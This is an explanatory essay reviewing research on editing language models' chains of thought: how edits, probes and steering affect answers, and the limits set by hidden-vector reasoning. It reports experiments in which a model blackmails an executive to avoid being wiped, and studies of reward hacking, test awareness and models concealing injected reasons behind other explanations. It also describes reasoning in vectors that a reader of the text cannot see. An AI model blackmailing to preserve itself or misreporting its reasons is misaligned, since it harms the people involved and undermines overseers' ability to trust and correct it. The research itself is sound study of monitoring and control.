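# The limits of chain-of-thought editing when a model's reasoning is unwritten or takes place in hidden vectors

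## What does it mean to edit a model's chain of thought?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. This practice grew out of a prompting technique, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) distinguished from other prompting methods because it adds to the model's output rather than its input. The model reads this output as it continues, so anyone who controls the software can stop it midway, edit what it has written and let it continue from the edited text.

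Chain-of-thought editing means changing a model's written reasoning and having the model continue from the changed text. Some researchers use it to test whether the written steps affect the answer. Others use it to redirect the model, for instance by deleting a plan to cheat on a test. A belief injection is an edit meant to make the model treat a chosen proposition as true in its later reasoning and its answer. The new text can come from outside the model (an off-policy edit) or from the model itself, when the experimenter has it rewrite a passage until the result is different (an on-policy edit).

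All these edits change words, so they can affect only the part of the reasoning that passes through words. The size of that part depends on how the network moves information from one word to the next.

### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a language model is given the problem "A shop has 17 boxes of 6 pens and sells 40 pens. How many are left?" Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formally describes the usual design, in which each layer has an attention part that gathers information from earlier positions and a feed-forward part that transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that a layer computes at one token position is called a hidden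 state, or activation. An output layer converts the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token.

Attention works somewhat like a lookup table. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every position. The key is roughly a label for what the position holds, and the value is the content that later positions receive if the key is relevant to them. The software stores these vectors in the key-value cache so it can reuse them for each new token.

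For the pen problem, the model might write "17 × 6 = 102. 102 − 40 = 62." and then answer 62. It writes one token at a time, and each token is added to the input for the next pass. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text so far, M is one forward pass and ⊕ means "append". They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in that time. The person has to work out again anything they didn't write on the board. The comparison still holds when the model stores keys and values, because the network could recompute them from the text.

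### Why the text matters

In a transformer, a hidden state in layer 10 draws on layer 9, at its own position and earlier ones, and never on layer 11. So in a model with L layers, information passes through at most L steps in one forward pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper.

Suppose a 30-layer model computes the product 102 in layer 20. The ten layers above can use it, at that position and at later ones. If the rest of the problem needs more than ten further layers, or something that only the lower layers compute, the model can get the result back to those layers only by writing "102" as a token, which the next pass reads in at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer can flow from later layers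 back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the text somewhere, and an editor can intervene there.

The rule guarantees that something passes through the text, but not that the words mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes a number sequence correctly but adds 10 to every entry it writes and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one back. If someone replaced an entry with 6, the program would read it as -4. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words in their ordinary sense because they were trained on so much human text, but expect that some kinds of further training could weaken this tendency.

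### What an edit changes inside the network

Suppose an experimenter stops the model after "17 × 6 = 102", changes 102 to 112 and restarts it. The problem statement and the characters "17 × 6 =" keep their hidden states, since no position attends to a later one. The network must recompute everything from the altered token onward. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, measured this effect by changing one field in the middle of a prompt. The keys and values before the field deviated by exactly 0.0, while those of every later token became invalid. That includes tokens whose wording stays the same, as *Callo* (2026) notes, because their context or position has changed.

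Experimenters often also delete the text that follows the edited step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a typical procedure: it alters one step, cuts the chain there, and makes the model continue from the corrupted version. Without the cut, a later line such as "102 − 40 = 62" would remain below an altered 112, and the model could copy the old result.

Li also tried to avoid recomputing everything after an edit. Each prompt contained a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and a status field. Li changed the status and recomputed the keys and values for that field alone, leaving the later ones unchanged. The model still acted on the old status. On Llama-3.1-8B, this shortcut scored −0.028, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the full effect of a clean rerun. While first processing the prompt, the network had already computed what the status implied and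 stored the result at later positions, many of them punctuation marks and line breaks. The decision depended on those positions and hardly at all on the field. When the model wrote a chain of thought before deciding, it read the status from the field again, and the shortcut worked fully on an 8-billion-parameter model.

When someone edits a chain of thought, the model recomputes everything after the edit. The prompt comes before the edit, so any conclusion the model has already stored at the prompt's positions stays the same.

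The model may continue from "17 × 6 = 112" by writing "112 − 40 = 72" and answering 72, or it may point out that 17 × 6 is 102 and correct the error. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, found that a small model they had trained to do long multiplication in writing followed some edits but not others. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the product changed from 59451 to 59471, as the arithmetic requires. In another problem, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1. The next written digit changed, but the result of that step stayed the same. The model had apparently learned that multiplying by 1 needs no working and copied the number from the question.

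### Two routes to the answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, describe the situation with three variables: the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. In the ideal case the prompt shapes the chain, the chain shapes the answer, and there is no other connection. A real model computes

p(chain, answer | prompt) = p(chain | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, chain),

and the prompt appears in the last factor too. The answer tokens can attend to the prompt directly, so a second route runs from prompt to answer and bypasses the words of the chain.

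Wang and colleagues closed the direct connection by blocking attention from the answer to the prompt. Some information about the prompt can still persist in the hidden states at the chain's positions, because the network computed those states while attending to the prompt. They count this as influence through the chain. For an editor, it belongs with the prompt's direct influence, because the visible words need not show it and the network attends to the same prompt when it recomputes those states after an edit.

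A hint in the prompt can influence a model's answer both directly and through the written chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and studied chains that never mentioned the hint. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the chain that the model had written without it, and recorded how much the probability of the hinted option rose. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the prompt and pasted in the chain that the model had written with it. With the professor's hint, the direct effect was clearly larger for gemma-3-4b-it on two of the three question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two of the three. When the hint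 was metadata in the prompt that gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. The share of a model's reasoning that passes through its text therefore varies with the hint and the question set, even for one model.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why the share matters. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it does not, so zero corresponds to 50% and positive values to more. Let the log-odds of a given answer be the sum of a direct part D and a text part T, so that the answer's probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(D + T)). An edit that reverses the written argument changes T from +1 to −1.

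| Direct part D | Probability before the edit (T = +1) | Probability after the edit (T = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 88% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% |

The edit lowers the log-odds by 2 in both rows, but an experimenter who records only the more probable answer would count it as a failure in the first row and a success in the second. The first answer's probability would fall below 50% only if the edited text contributed less than −3. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the text played no part, and the shift in probability is more informative than the final choice.

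Real networks will not follow this sum exactly. New text can change which parts of the prompt the model attends to, which can also change D. If the model corrects the altered line, T moves back towards its old value.

### What would count as a belief

If the model continues with 112 − 40 = 72, it does not necessarily believe that 17 × 6 is 112. For belief injection, a belief is a proposition that the model relies on in the next line, in the answer, and in other questions where the same fact matters.

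The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that to understand an AI system we need to know its propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, each of which is directed at a proposition. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system whether it represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, since it could take the proposition to be true or aim to make it true. Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether machines have minds by allowing for generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat can have towards the temperature of a room.

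Chalmers notes that on many philosophical theories, what an internal state represents depends on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Editing a chain of thought tests use, because it changes a sentence and shows what follows. Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights (the numbers fixed in training). A chain-of-thought edit doesn't change the weights, so it can at most produce an occurrent belief that lasts while the altered text remains in the model's context. Whatever the weights encode about 17 × 6 can still contradict that belief.

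Editing a model's chain of thought may change what the model accepts for one calculation without changing what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for belief: a system's beliefs should mostly be true, fit together, occur across different domains and guide behaviour. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that a state could meet these conditions and still be mere acceptance, in which a system treats a proposition as good enough to act on in one context without holding it true. If a model uses an edited value of 112 throughout one calculation but gives 102 when asked again in different words, it seems only to have accepted 112. Friedman and Duede argue that distinguishing belief from acceptance requires observing behaviour across many contexts, so a single edited calculation is not enough.

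Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes, such as the goal of winning a chess game and a confidence of 0.8 that a certain move will win it. A chain of thought resembles such a log because it consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But it often misreports the internal process, is likely to omit key attitudes, and can serve as a log only for systems that actually reason by means of it. Someone who edits a chain of thought cannot edit attitudes that the model never wrote there.

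### Two ways for an edit to miss

An ordinary model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Changing that 1 to a 2 would alter the description of a method the model had not used. Still, the number of layers in a forward pass limits how many dependent steps such a model can take before it has to write something down.

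Other models are built to reason in vectors. A latent reasoning model carries intermediate steps forward in hidden vectors where an ordinary model would emit words, and a looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. Researchers sometimes call this kind of reasoning neuralese. In both designs, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer without being written as text, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts. An ordinary model eventually has to write down intermediate results as a calculation gets longer, so an edit to its chain of thought may well change its answer to a long multiplication even if a similar edit has no effect on a two-digit sum. A model that reasons in vectors can do the extra steps without writing them down.

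## When does text inserted into the chain of thought change the outcome?

If someone changes a line in a model's chain of thought to a mistake such as "17 × 6 = 112", the model may carry the mistake through to its answer or correct it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* calls these outcomes error propagation and self-correction, and adds silent bypass, in which the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake. To redirect a model, an editor needs it to carry the new line forward. Two teams compared text that a model had generated itself with text from outside, and they reached opposite conclusions about which works better for this.

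### Resampled sentences against borrowed ones

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether inserting one sentence into a model's chain of thought changes its decision. The inserted sentence is one that might make the model hesitate, such as a doubt, an ethical objection or an alternative. In the main scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Without an inserted sentence, the model sometimes blackmails him. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

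The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand, copied some from other models, and copied some from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, they stopped the model at the chosen point, had it generate a batch of possible next sentences, and kept those closest in meaning to the kind they wanted. The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing the behaviour by up to 100%. Because that figure is a maximum, and the near-zero effect is typical of off-policy edits, the typical gap between the methods is smaller than these results make it look.

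The gap between resampled and foreign sentences was also much smaller in the lines right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67% of the resampled sentences and 62–65% of the foreign ones. It ignored 11% of the resampled sentences and about a quarter of the foreign ones. Foreign sentences therefore usually affected what the model wrote next, but the effect seldom lasted until the decision.

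The model's only input is the text, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as an identical resampled one. Resampling can help only by finding wording that fits the context. In one chain from Macar and colleagues, the model had raised the possibility that a third person might get hold of the executive's passcode. The resampled sentence described this idea as speculative, and the model wrote to the board about business risks instead. In another chain, a borrowed sentence expressed uncertainty without specifying about what, and the model went on sorting its email. Likely wording was not enough either, since sentences written by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities still had weaker effects than resampled ones.

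In mathematics, the order partly reversed. On problems from the MATH benchmark, the models ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of the resampled ones. They changed their plan after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 55% of the resampled ones. Resampled sentences still had a slightly stronger local effect, scoring 3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. A request to check the last step makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation, whereas an objection to a plan has to fit the plan.

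### The opposite result

Another group of researchers later compared three editing methods on three models in five settings. The settings covered blackmail, harmful requests, requests that the model would be retrained for refusing, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). The first method inserted fixed steering text at random points, on average once every tenth of the chain. The second watched for phrases that signalled the unwanted behaviour and replaced them with fixed text. The third, an on-policy method, cut the chain at such a phrase and had the model continue from there, trying up to ten times until the phrase no longer appeared. The researchers counted a run as a success if its final output showed the intended behaviour.

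Random insertion worked best in most of the five settings. Targeted replacement was competitive only on reward hacking. Resampling did little in any setting, and allowing more interventions did not help. Insertions raised the success rate further even after the researchers had tuned the prompt to push in the same direction.

Every method had a success rate near 0% on harmful requests with the ordinary prompt, because the model refused almost at once and left hardly any reasoning to edit. With steering text added to the prompt, the model deliberated for longer and the edits began to have an effect. The new prompt itself also favoured compliance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the role of longer reasoning. It still shows that an edit needs some deliberation to act on. A model may also settle its answer before it writes a long chain, which is harder to see than a quick refusal.

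The group also looked at 30 failures of targeted replacement on harmful requests. In 83% of them, the software missed the model's wording and so never made the edit that should have redirected the model. In the other 17%, the chain of thought followed the edit but the final output did not. Most of these failures therefore provide little evidence about whether models follow edited text.

### Why the two teams disagree

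Both teams tested blackmail, and both used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Different subject matter therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

Much of the difference comes from what each team meant by resampling. Macar and colleagues added content by sampling until the model produced a sentence with a particular meaning, such as an ethical objection, and keeping that sentence. The other team sampled until a phrase disappeared and accepted whatever replaced it, which might be the same plan in other words.

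*Thought Branches* contains evidence that deleting sentences is a weak intervention. Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence, let the model continue, and deleted the idea again if it came back. They defined the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this took. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and the blackmail rate hardly depended on them. Sentences that laid out a plan took more rounds to remove, and removing them for good had a larger effect. Deleting a tell-tale word once will therefore mostly leave the plan in place. The second team likewise reported that once a model was heading towards a behaviour, resampling produced new phrasings of it.

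The results still conflict on fixed text from outside the model, which failed in one experiment and succeeded in the other, perhaps partly because the number of insertions differed. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of a single sentence, which the model's later text could soon override, while random insertion kept repeating the message. Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how small influences add up. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B more likely to choose a particular wrong answer, and for each question they picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted longer and longer portions of that chain into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change.

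But the amount of inserted text can't be the full explanation. In the blackmail setting, the second team varied the spacing of its insertions from about 12% of the chain to about 3% and got similar results.

The content of the text probably matters at least as much. Macar and colleagues inserted brief hesitations, which a model can incorporate into its reasoning and still reach the same decision. The other team wrote steering text for each setting to produce a specific outcome.

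The two teams also measured different things. Macar and colleagues started from chains that had led to blackmail and measured how much one insertion changed the blackmail rate from that point on, often with much of the plan already written. The other team edited new runs as the model generated them and counted final outputs. A method could score low on the first measure and high on the second even if the model treated inserted text the same way in both. Neither team varied the number of edits, their content and their source independently, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

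### Hints that name the outcome

If definite content matters most, inserting a single sentence that says what the answer should be should be able to change the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using a method they call Thought Injection. They asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and chose 50 questions for which the models' answers nearly always included a particular item. They then inserted a hint into the chain of thought telling the model to leave that item out. A "plausible" hint gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, while an "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason.

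The researchers used three models and 100 samples per question to collect 15,000 answers without a hint and 30,000 with one. They then asked each model why it had left the item out, and counted an acknowledgement only if the model gave the injected reason and presented it as its own.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
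|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

These are very large effects for off-policy text. The choice of questions contributed to them, since there is no strictly correct list of great scientists and a model can drop Einstein without contradicting anything it has worked out. The quality of the reason made surprisingly little difference, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B the absurd reason worked better than the sensible one. The models seem to have followed the instruction to omit the item regardless of how good the reason was.

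When asked about the omission, the models usually gave some other reason, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. They ran a control in which the hint gave an obvious reason, for example that Newton lived too early for a list of twentieth-century scientists. The models repeated that reason more than 95% of the time, which shows that the scoring can detect an acknowledgement. But a model can use general knowledge instead of the hint to explain why Newton is missing, so the control doesn't show that the models knew why they had left out Einstein and hid it. The acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 may also be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 hinted answers, which would include many in which that model had still listed the item.

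The hint was at best a partial success at injecting a belief. It controlled the list, but the reason stated in the hint mostly failed to carry over to the next question, where a model that believed it would be expected to use it. The hint's location also affected how the models described it. When Hao and colleagues put the hint in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user, but when the hint was in the chain of thought, the model restated it as its own intention.

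### How models return to the right answer

When a problem has a correct answer, a model can return to it after its chain of thought is disturbed. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's own correct chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, disturbed it there, and generated eight continuations. Some disturbances were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model or a paraphrase of everything so far. Others were noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The rest were misleading, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

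In most cases, a majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer, and larger models generally did better than small ones. Results in science and logic were similar. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after as many as five wrong steps, with their own reasoning in between. Repeated insertion may change a model's decision about blackmail, but it has much less effect on arithmetic the model can do.

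Models often wrote something like "Wait" just after an intervention. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share jumped after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, however, removed hedges and second thoughts, leaving doubt in about 7% of the rewritten sentences. The model then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in about 8% of its sentences. Although the paraphrase kept the meaning, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the insertion of false facts. It also shortened the chain by 22–62% in seven of the nine models, but made it more than three times as long in the other two.

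Models can need much more reasoning to recover from inserted text. A stray Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the reasoning more than 200% longer on average, wherever it was inserted. Two models raised that average considerably; for the other seven, the increase ranged from 53% to 167%. An invented fact added much less, about 20% for the median model. Someone who checked only the final answers would see almost no effect, even from an edit that tripled the amount of reasoning.

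Von Recum and colleagues call doubt a central recovery mechanism, but the evidence that it causes recovery is modest. Chains that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't. The researchers also added "Wait" after each disturbance on the logic problems. When the disturbance was an unrelated chain placed early, the share of problems on which most continuations were correct rose by about 20 percentage points. After a wrong step or a false fact, it rose by about one point or less, perhaps because there was little room to improve. The ability of the model that finished the chain mattered far more. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when it took over a disturbed chain from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the smaller model recovered 67% of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B.

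An earlier experiment makes models look much more fragile. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, opened each model's chain of thought with empty rambling, a faulty solution, or reasoning about a different question, rather than the model's own correct work, and let the model continue. Every type of text reduced accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. The models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, could mostly tell that a thought was irrelevant when asked to judge it, but failed to drop it when it appeared as their own reasoning. With short irrelevant openings, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

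Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures on such openings. In 29, the model re-examined its reasoning at least once, but it checked only its current calculation and never noticed that it was answering the wrong question. Of 30 successes, 16 came from noticing the mismatch during the chain, nine from going back to the question in the final response, and five from lucky guesses. The model also tended to attend strongly to the user's question when it recovered, which suggests that the recovery came through the direct route from prompt to answer. Doubt therefore seems to help when it leads the model back to the question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with faulty solutions and with full solutions to a slightly different question, but accuracy on these still reached only about half its normal level.

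The two experiments differ mainly in what the edit leaves in place. Von Recum and colleagues usually altered one step and kept the sound reasoning before it. Yang and colleagues gave the model no sound reasoning to return to, and their longest insertions continued to a final answer.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answer correctly even when an injected error has corrupted the written reasoning, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that the model repaired its text. A text warning may also do nothing if the false belief was introduced through hidden vectors. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers intervened on hidden vectors to change what four models took a request to be about. They then tried text warnings, one of which named the true topic. The models returned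 to that topic in essentially no cases, though with one warning they mentioned both the true and the false topic in 13% of cases.

### Noticing an edit and resisting it

Off-policy text might fail to change the outcome because the model recognises that it didn't write the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with authors from the UK AI Security Institute. They used harmless preferences, such as independent or blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings of the question. They then gave the model reasoning for the other option and separately measured whether it returned to its usual choice (resistance) and whether, when asked, it said that the text was not its own (recognition).

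Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted altered reasoning, returning to its usual choice, in 48.6% of cases. Its detection score was 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This score averages the accuracy on altered and unaltered text, and the model never raised a false alarm, so it caught about 35% of the alterations. In 25% of cases it resisted without identifying the text as foreign, and in 11% it identified the text but went along with it anyway. Across all the models and types of alteration, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. More explicit questioning could raise detection by Claude Opus 4.5 to 95%. One limitation is that the researchers had to write the altered reasoning into a visible block marked as thinking, because the developers of closed models don't let outsiders edit the real hidden reasoning.

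Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the chains of four open models. Without a warning that changes were possible, the models detected the edits no better than chance. With a warning, they did only modestly better, even when the researchers had cut off half the chain or swapped in a different model's reasoning. They detected changes in other models' chains about as well as in their own. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it in 42.5–89.5% of cases, but they almost never located a paraphrased or missing step. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models react to oddities in the reasoning and have no special sense of their own style.

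This makes it unlikely that the off-policy edits in *Thought Branches* had little effect because the model recognized them as insertions. A model can abandon an inserted sentence because it doesn't fit the model's plan or contradicts a stable preference, without detecting that someone else wrote it. Disguising an edit's style may therefore make it harder to detect without making it much more effective.

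### Conditions under which an edit holds

Timing strongly affects the outcome. Von Recum and colleagues found that early disturbances damaged correct chains more than late ones. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) instead examined chains in which Qwen3-4B had failed a competition problem. The researchers cut each chain at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each, with no inserted text. In the examples they show, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but beyond a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. An edit is therefore best placed before that drop, while several outcomes are still likely.

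Even a very short insertion from another model can change the outcome. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) inserted eight tokens from another model at position 50 of the chain, which changed what the main model wrote next and improved its results on hard problems that it often failed on its own. The inserted text was deliberately off-policy, and it helped because it led the model into a line of reasoning that it rarely tried unaided.

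Later in the chain, an editor has to displace a plan that already exists. Deleting one sentence is seldom enough, because the model tends to write the idea again. New text is more likely to work if it names a specific outcome or objects to the written plan. Repeating it may help where a single general remark would lose its effect.

The task limits how much inserted text can change the outcome. Hao and colleagues could remove Einstein from a list with one sentence because the question didn't require him to be there. In a solvable mathematics problem, the model can check the new text against the question, and a strong model usually will unless the edit has replaced the whole line of reasoning or removed the model's habit of doubting it.

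## What if the model has settled its answer before it writes?

A model can answer some easy questions without writing out any reasoning. If it has settled on an answer by the time it finishes reading the prompt, the chain of thought that follows is post-hoc reasoning, a written argument for that answer. Readers can rarely tell this from the text alone, because such an argument can look just like reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers therefore examine the hidden states that the network computes before the first word of reasoning.

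### Predicting the answer from the prompt

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied linear probes to five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models can write out their reasoning when asked but are not reasoning models. They answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few premises.

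Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the hidden state at that last colon for 500 questions and let the model reason and answer. They then averaged the states separately for the questions it had answered "yes" and those it had answered "no". The difference between the averages,

w = μ(yes) − μ(no),

is a direction in the space of hidden states. For 500 new questions, they measured how closely the state at the colon lined up with w and used that score to predict the answer.

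They report the accuracy of these predictions as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On most tasks the AUC was above 0.9. To test whether the written chain mattered, the researchers took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the chain with either an ellipsis or a lightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

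| Task | Probe AUC before the chain | Answer changed after ellipsis | Answer changed after opposite argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where writing a chain of thought helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of those questions right without one and 89.6% with one. In an earlier experiment on Gemma 2 9B alone, with 100 training questions per task, the probes had an AUC above 0.9 on every task except logical deduction.

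An accurate prediction from a probe doesn't prove that the model has already made a decision. When Cox and colleagues converted the probe directions into vocabulary, the anachronism probe mapped to words such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. They suggest that the probes pick up general concepts, such as implausibility, from which the answer follows. The hidden state might encode that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima before any part of the network has fixed the answer.

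### Steering towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues used activation steering to test whether the direction w influences the answer. At every token the model generated, they added αw to the hidden state at one layer, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

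Steering along w flipped more than 50% of answers, and more than steering along random directions did for every model and task. But random steering also had a considerable effect, because strong enough steering in any direction damages a model's reasoning. A model that can only guess gets half of all yes/no questions wrong, so the random flip rate tended to level off at around 50%. The evidence is clearest for the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which random steering disrupted less than it did the smaller ones.

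The researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning that led to the flipped answers. They expected two kinds of failure. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the wrong answer. For example, one prompt stated that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but the steered model wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and concluded that Ada had come first. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. In one case, a steered model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

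In the earlier Gemma experiment, these two patterns accounted for 65 of 69 flipped answers on sports questions. The newer study found much more incoherence, meaning answers that combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In a random sample of 200 classified answers from all its models and tasks, 108 were incoherent, 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. Incoherent answers became more common as the steering got stronger.

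Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows the decision reaching the answer without passing through the written reasoning. But they kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so the push could simply have switched the answer directly after a sound argument. They also began pushing only after the prompt, so they did not change the state that the probe had read. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can control the answer, but it is less direct evidence that the state formed at the prompt normally does so.

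Cox and colleagues tried the method on only one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and it largely failed. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. They suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought itself.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They tried to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function, or respond without one. A probe predicted this choice before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. Some of that accuracy may come from the prompts, since some offer no tools and so leave the model little to decide.

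Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test, while a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task flipped none. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because its architecture, which sends each token through only some of the network's parts, needs a different technique. The lack of steering results for that model may therefore reflect the method more than anything about reasoning models.

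Written reasoning didn't protect the models from steering. On one test, the strongest steering turned 62% of Qwen3-4B's "no tool" choices into tool calls when the model reasoned first, and only 29% when it didn't. In many cases the chain of thought justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

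### Why an edit leaves the decision in place

Suppose a model has to judge whether "Kylian Mbappé went in studs up" is a plausible sentence. While reading the prompt, the model computes hidden states that favour "plausible". The model then writes that Mbappé is a footballer and that going in studs up happens in football. An editor changes the second claim to say that going in studs up happens in basketball.

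The original sentence resulted from the model's decision, so replacing it doesn't undo that decision. The prompt's hidden states still favour "plausible", and the model continues from them as well as from the edited sentence. It may correct the sentence, find another argument, or ignore the sentence and answer "plausible".

However, the replacement is also new input, and it can contain an argument against the settled answer. This explains why the two text interventions in the table had such different effects. An ellipsis removes the original argument without adding another, so the model usually gives the answer it already had. An opposite argument gives the model a reason to change its answer. In their main text, Cox and colleagues describe the models as highly robust to both interventions, but their detailed results show that opposite arguments changed 52–78% of the answers on anachronisms.

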